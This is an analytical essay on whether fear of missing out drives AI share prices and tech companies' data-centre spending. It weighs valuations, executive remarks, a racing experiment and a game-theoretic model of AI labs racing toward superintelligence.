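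This is weak evidence against a bubble. Marks published his own warning about internet shares on the first business day of 2000, about ten weeks before they peaked. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, had asked about "irrational exuberance" as early as 1996. Worry doesn't necessarily stop people from buying either. The fund manager in the example above would buy even if she were certain the asset was overpriced.

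The valuations 董 cites are better evidence, but they are mixed. The five largest technology companies cost about 23 times their expected profits, compared with about 65 times just before the 2000 peak. But the S&P 500 cost about 41 times its average profits over the past ten years, close to the record of 44 set in 1999. Fast profit growth would produce this combination, because a ten-year average includes years when profits were much smaller. The lower figure depends on analysts' forecasts, and if profits turned out to be half what they expect, 23 times would have been 46.

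Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. An investor who had calmly forecast these results would have paid a high price for the shares, as would one who was afraid of missing out. The results don't show whether the profits will last, because Nvidia earns them from other companies' spending on AI. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist whom 董 quotes, says that chipmakers are subsidising purchases that would not otherwise happen.

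Anthropic's share listing on 19 November 2026 is just as ambiguous. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, by the Associated Press, reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and was worth about $1.75 trillion after the first day. The shares rose 17 per cent that day, whereas Marks remembers internet shares that tripled on their first day. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45 per cent above that price by 4 December. Buyers chasing a rise could cause such a swing, but so could disagreement about a young company's future profits, especially as Anthropic had sold only about 5 per cent of its shares.

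The clearest signs of FOMO come from how people talk about buying. Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom, said the boom had attracted investors who had no idea what they were investing in and behaved as if they were in a casino. Sam Stovall, an investment strategist, met a New York newsstand owner who wanted him to print research reports on AI shares. Both stories come from 董, and they fit Marks's view in Oaktree Capital's 2025 memo that wide participation by people outside finance is a symptom of a bubble. But they are only anecdotes, and the newsstand owner was at least trying to find out what he would be buying.

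Investors' behaviour after a fall may be more revealing. *橡树资本：AI狂热降温，当前转变属于健康调整* (新浪财经, 2026) reported that Marks welcomed the autumn decline because it had weakened the belief that AI shares could never fall. Two days later, *Billionaire Howard Marks Has a Warning for AI Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reported his warning against mistaking a lower price for a reason to buy. Suppose a share drops from $100 to $80 while its expected annual profit drops from $5 to $3. Its price has risen from 20 times expected profit to nearly 27 times. Someone who regretted missing it at $100 may see a second chance, but would be paying more for each dollar of expected profit.

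## Fear of falling behind among AI companies

Much of the profit that draws investors to AI shares comes from a few technology companies that are buying chips and building data centres. Melissa Otto of S&P Global estimates that spending on technology infrastructure will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta expects to invest between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

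Critics of this spending don't all blame fear. *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them* (Hoffman, 2026) points to shareholders who have not yet objected. The investment bank Jefferies expects the boom to destroy a great deal of American capital (Shontell, 2026, *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*), but such losses wouldn't show that fear caused the spending. *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM* (Mousicos, 2025) does blame fear, but it relies on IBM's survey of AI customers, not of the companies building AI.

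Some of the industry's leaders have come closer to describing this fear. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in December 2025 that competition between companies, and with authoritarian countries, creates "a lot of pressure to push things". He included himself among those at risk of overextending. Bill Gates compared AI with the internet boom, when many "me, too" companies fell behind and burned through their capital. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that he was worried about the world's plans for building computing capacity, but not about OpenAI's. Amodei described competitive pressure and Gates described herding, either of which could involve anxiety about being left out, though neither man said so.

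### How executives defend the spending

In July 2024 Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, asked the managers of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whether the industry might have built too much capacity by the following year. Chief executive Sundar Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to the transcript of Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). He argued that spare data centres would not go to waste, because they last a long time and Alphabet could use them across its products.

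Alphabet's capital spending that quarter was $13 billion. Meta alone spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company can find other uses for a small surplus more easily than for a large one. Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, was still making a similar case that October. "By the time you need it, it's too late," she said (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

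Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, considers building too slowly a greater risk than overspending. Molla's *Zuckerberg* reports that he told the journalist Alex Heath in 2025 that AI was quite possibly a bubble. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but "the risk is higher on the other side". According to Heise's *Mark Zuckerberg considers "bursting of the AI bubble" possible*, he reasoned that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, might arrive earlier than expected. A company that had built too slowly would then be behind in the technology on which most new products depend. Fortune (2025) adds that Meta had committed to spending at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, though this figure also covers ordinary business operations and new staff.

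Both men also give reasons that have little to do with rivals. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) says that strong demand raised revenue from Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power, by 82 per cent in a year. Zuckerberg expects AI to improve Meta's recommendations and ad targeting, according to Fortune (2026). These reasons would justify building more data centres even if no competitor were building any, so some of the spending is ordinary investment. But current demand can't justify the spending meant to prepare for superintelligence arriving early, which may not happen.

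### When overbuilding is worth the risk

The underinvestment argument can be sound. A hypothetical company will waste $200 billion if it builds and the technology disappoints, and will miss $600 billion of profit if it holds back and the technology succeeds. If the chance of success is *p*, building has an expected cost of $200 billion × (1 − *p*), and holding back has an expected cost of $600 billion × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 25 per cent. Above that, the company should build, even if failure is more likely than success.

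The threshold moves a lot when the costs change. If the spare data centres kept half their value, as Pichai's argument suggests they might, overbuilding would waste only $100 billion and the threshold would drop to about 14 per cent. If a latecomer could buy or copy the technology cheaply, so that missing out cost only $200 billion, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Anyone using this argument needs estimates of both costs and of the chance of success. Zuckerberg gave a rough figure for the wasted money but not for the other two, and Pichai gave no figures. They may have made careful estimates in private, but a listener can't tell from their public remarks whether they did or were simply afraid.

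A company that overbuilds may also lose its existing business, on top of the money it wasted on new data centres. Zuckerberg, quoted by Kiplinger, said that companies in earlier infrastructure booms borrowed too much and went out of business when demand was slow to arrive. Meta is still very profitable, but its free cash flow is negative, so it has less room for a mistake than it had a year ago.

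Companies also have to decide how much to build. Suppose a company already plans to spend $100 billion and is considering another $40 billion. If the extra money would raise its chance of winning a $600 billion prize from 30 to 33 per cent, that increase is worth only $18 billion. The company should not spend the extra $40 billion, although the same prize may well justify the first $100 billion. The argument that missing out would cost more can therefore justify being in the race without justifying every increase in spending.

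If two competitors also add $40 billion, all three companies may have the same chance of winning as before. But if one company refused to match the others, its chance might fall from 30 to 20 per cent, which would cost it $60 billion. Its fear of falling behind would then be well founded, even though the three companies together would be better off if none of them had spent the extra money.

### An experiment on racing

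Fernández Domingos and Han built a small version of this problem for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited people online and paired them, and each person played a company developing a technology. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved her one and a half. Each choice also earned points:

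| Player's choice | Points if the rival chose Safe | Points if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split them. A winner, or a player who tied, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything she had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on her group. If the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

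Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main hypotheses in advance. They expected fewer Unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The clearest finding was that players responded to each other. A rival's Unsafe choice predicted a player's own Unsafe choice in the next round, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). If a player is level with her rival, has just chosen Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either, the coefficient implies about a 65 per cent chance that she chooses Unsafe after her rival chooses Unsafe.

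The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being further ahead made a player less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant without first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimates instead suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

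Fernández Domingos and Han describe these patterns as consistent with a fear of falling behind, but they inferred the fear from the players' choices and did not measure it. A player without that fear could have had good reasons to make the same choices. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them switched to Unsafe for a single round, she would win the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, for an expected 99 points, and her rival would get fewer than 9. The rival could force a tie by also choosing Unsafe for one round, which would raise her expected score to 54.

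So players who copy an Unsafe rival, or take a risk to catch up, may simply be playing the game well. An experiment that kept the players' positions visible but removed every reward for speed would help to separate strategy from fear, because anyone who still rushed after falling behind would gain no points by it.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster AI companies go because they are competing. It models three labs during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A higher share ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three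 labs.

Gan works out how large a cut in risk each lab would need before accepting one more month of delay. Risk here means the sum of the monthly risks. At racing speed this sum is 139 per cent, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing labs accept another month only if it takes at least 8.3 percentage points off the sum, and this figure has three parts:

| | Racing labs | Separate labs, no contest | Common rule |
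|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting (profits come later) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unshared risk | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut in risk needed for a month's delay | 8.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Computing power spent on research | 50% | 0.33% | 0.06% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | 55 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 12% | 6% |

In the model, each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own research adds, so delay must reduce that danger three times as much to seem worthwhile as it would if the lab counted all of it. The labs also compete, because one that finishes earlier is more likely to become the commercial leader. Under a common rule, all three finish together, so speed no longer improves anyone's odds. The rule is based on what is best for the labs jointly, and leaves out customers' gains from faster progress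 and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe.

These numbers describe a scenario, and the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI developments. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then sets the contest's strength at the level that makes this their best choice. At that level, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, but a one-month lead over two equally advanced rivals raises its chance of winning only from 33 to 35 per cent.

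The 7.5 is therefore what remains after accounting for discounting and unshared risk, and it would include anything else that makes labs hurry. If the real prize justified only half of the 7.5 and the rest came from executives' exaggerated fear of losing, Gan's method would still count all of it as contest. When Gan halves the contest's strength, the labs spend 8 per cent of their computing power on research, the period lasts 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 per cent. If exaggerated fear did supply half, correcting the executives' beliefs would slow the race by 11 months, without any agreement between them.

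The contest's share of the danger is also less certain than the table suggests. In Gan's calculation, removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab must first count all the risk it creates, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because a lab that ignores most of the danger can chase the prize harder. If the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the two figures are 69 and 20 per cent.

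### Slowing down alone or together

In this model, a lab that slows down alone doesn't reduce the risk much. If one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two only cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three labs. The restrained lab also gives up most of its chance at the prize, so its managers have reason to refuse even if they aren't anxious.

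On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast labs develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. The accord could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. But when Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the labs respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent.

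Suppose a lab's managers offered to slow down if their rivals did. The offer would suggest that they care about their lab's relative position, or that they think their own restraint would do little to prevent a catastrophe while rivals carry on. Managers who cared only about their own lab's progress would set its pace without waiting for anyone else. The offer wouldn't show that the managers were afraid, because an executive who dreads being overtaken and one who has calmly worked through Gan's calculation could both make it. If the labs reached an agreement and reliable checks showed that competitors had slowed down, the calm executive would slow down too, but the frightened one might find reasons to distrust the checks.

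An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive wrote that any policy delaying American models "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Such a delay would also hurt Meta, so he is not a neutral judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If this is right, the fear of being overtaken by China rests partly on a mistake about China's aims, but Americans who act on that fear could give China a reason to start racing.
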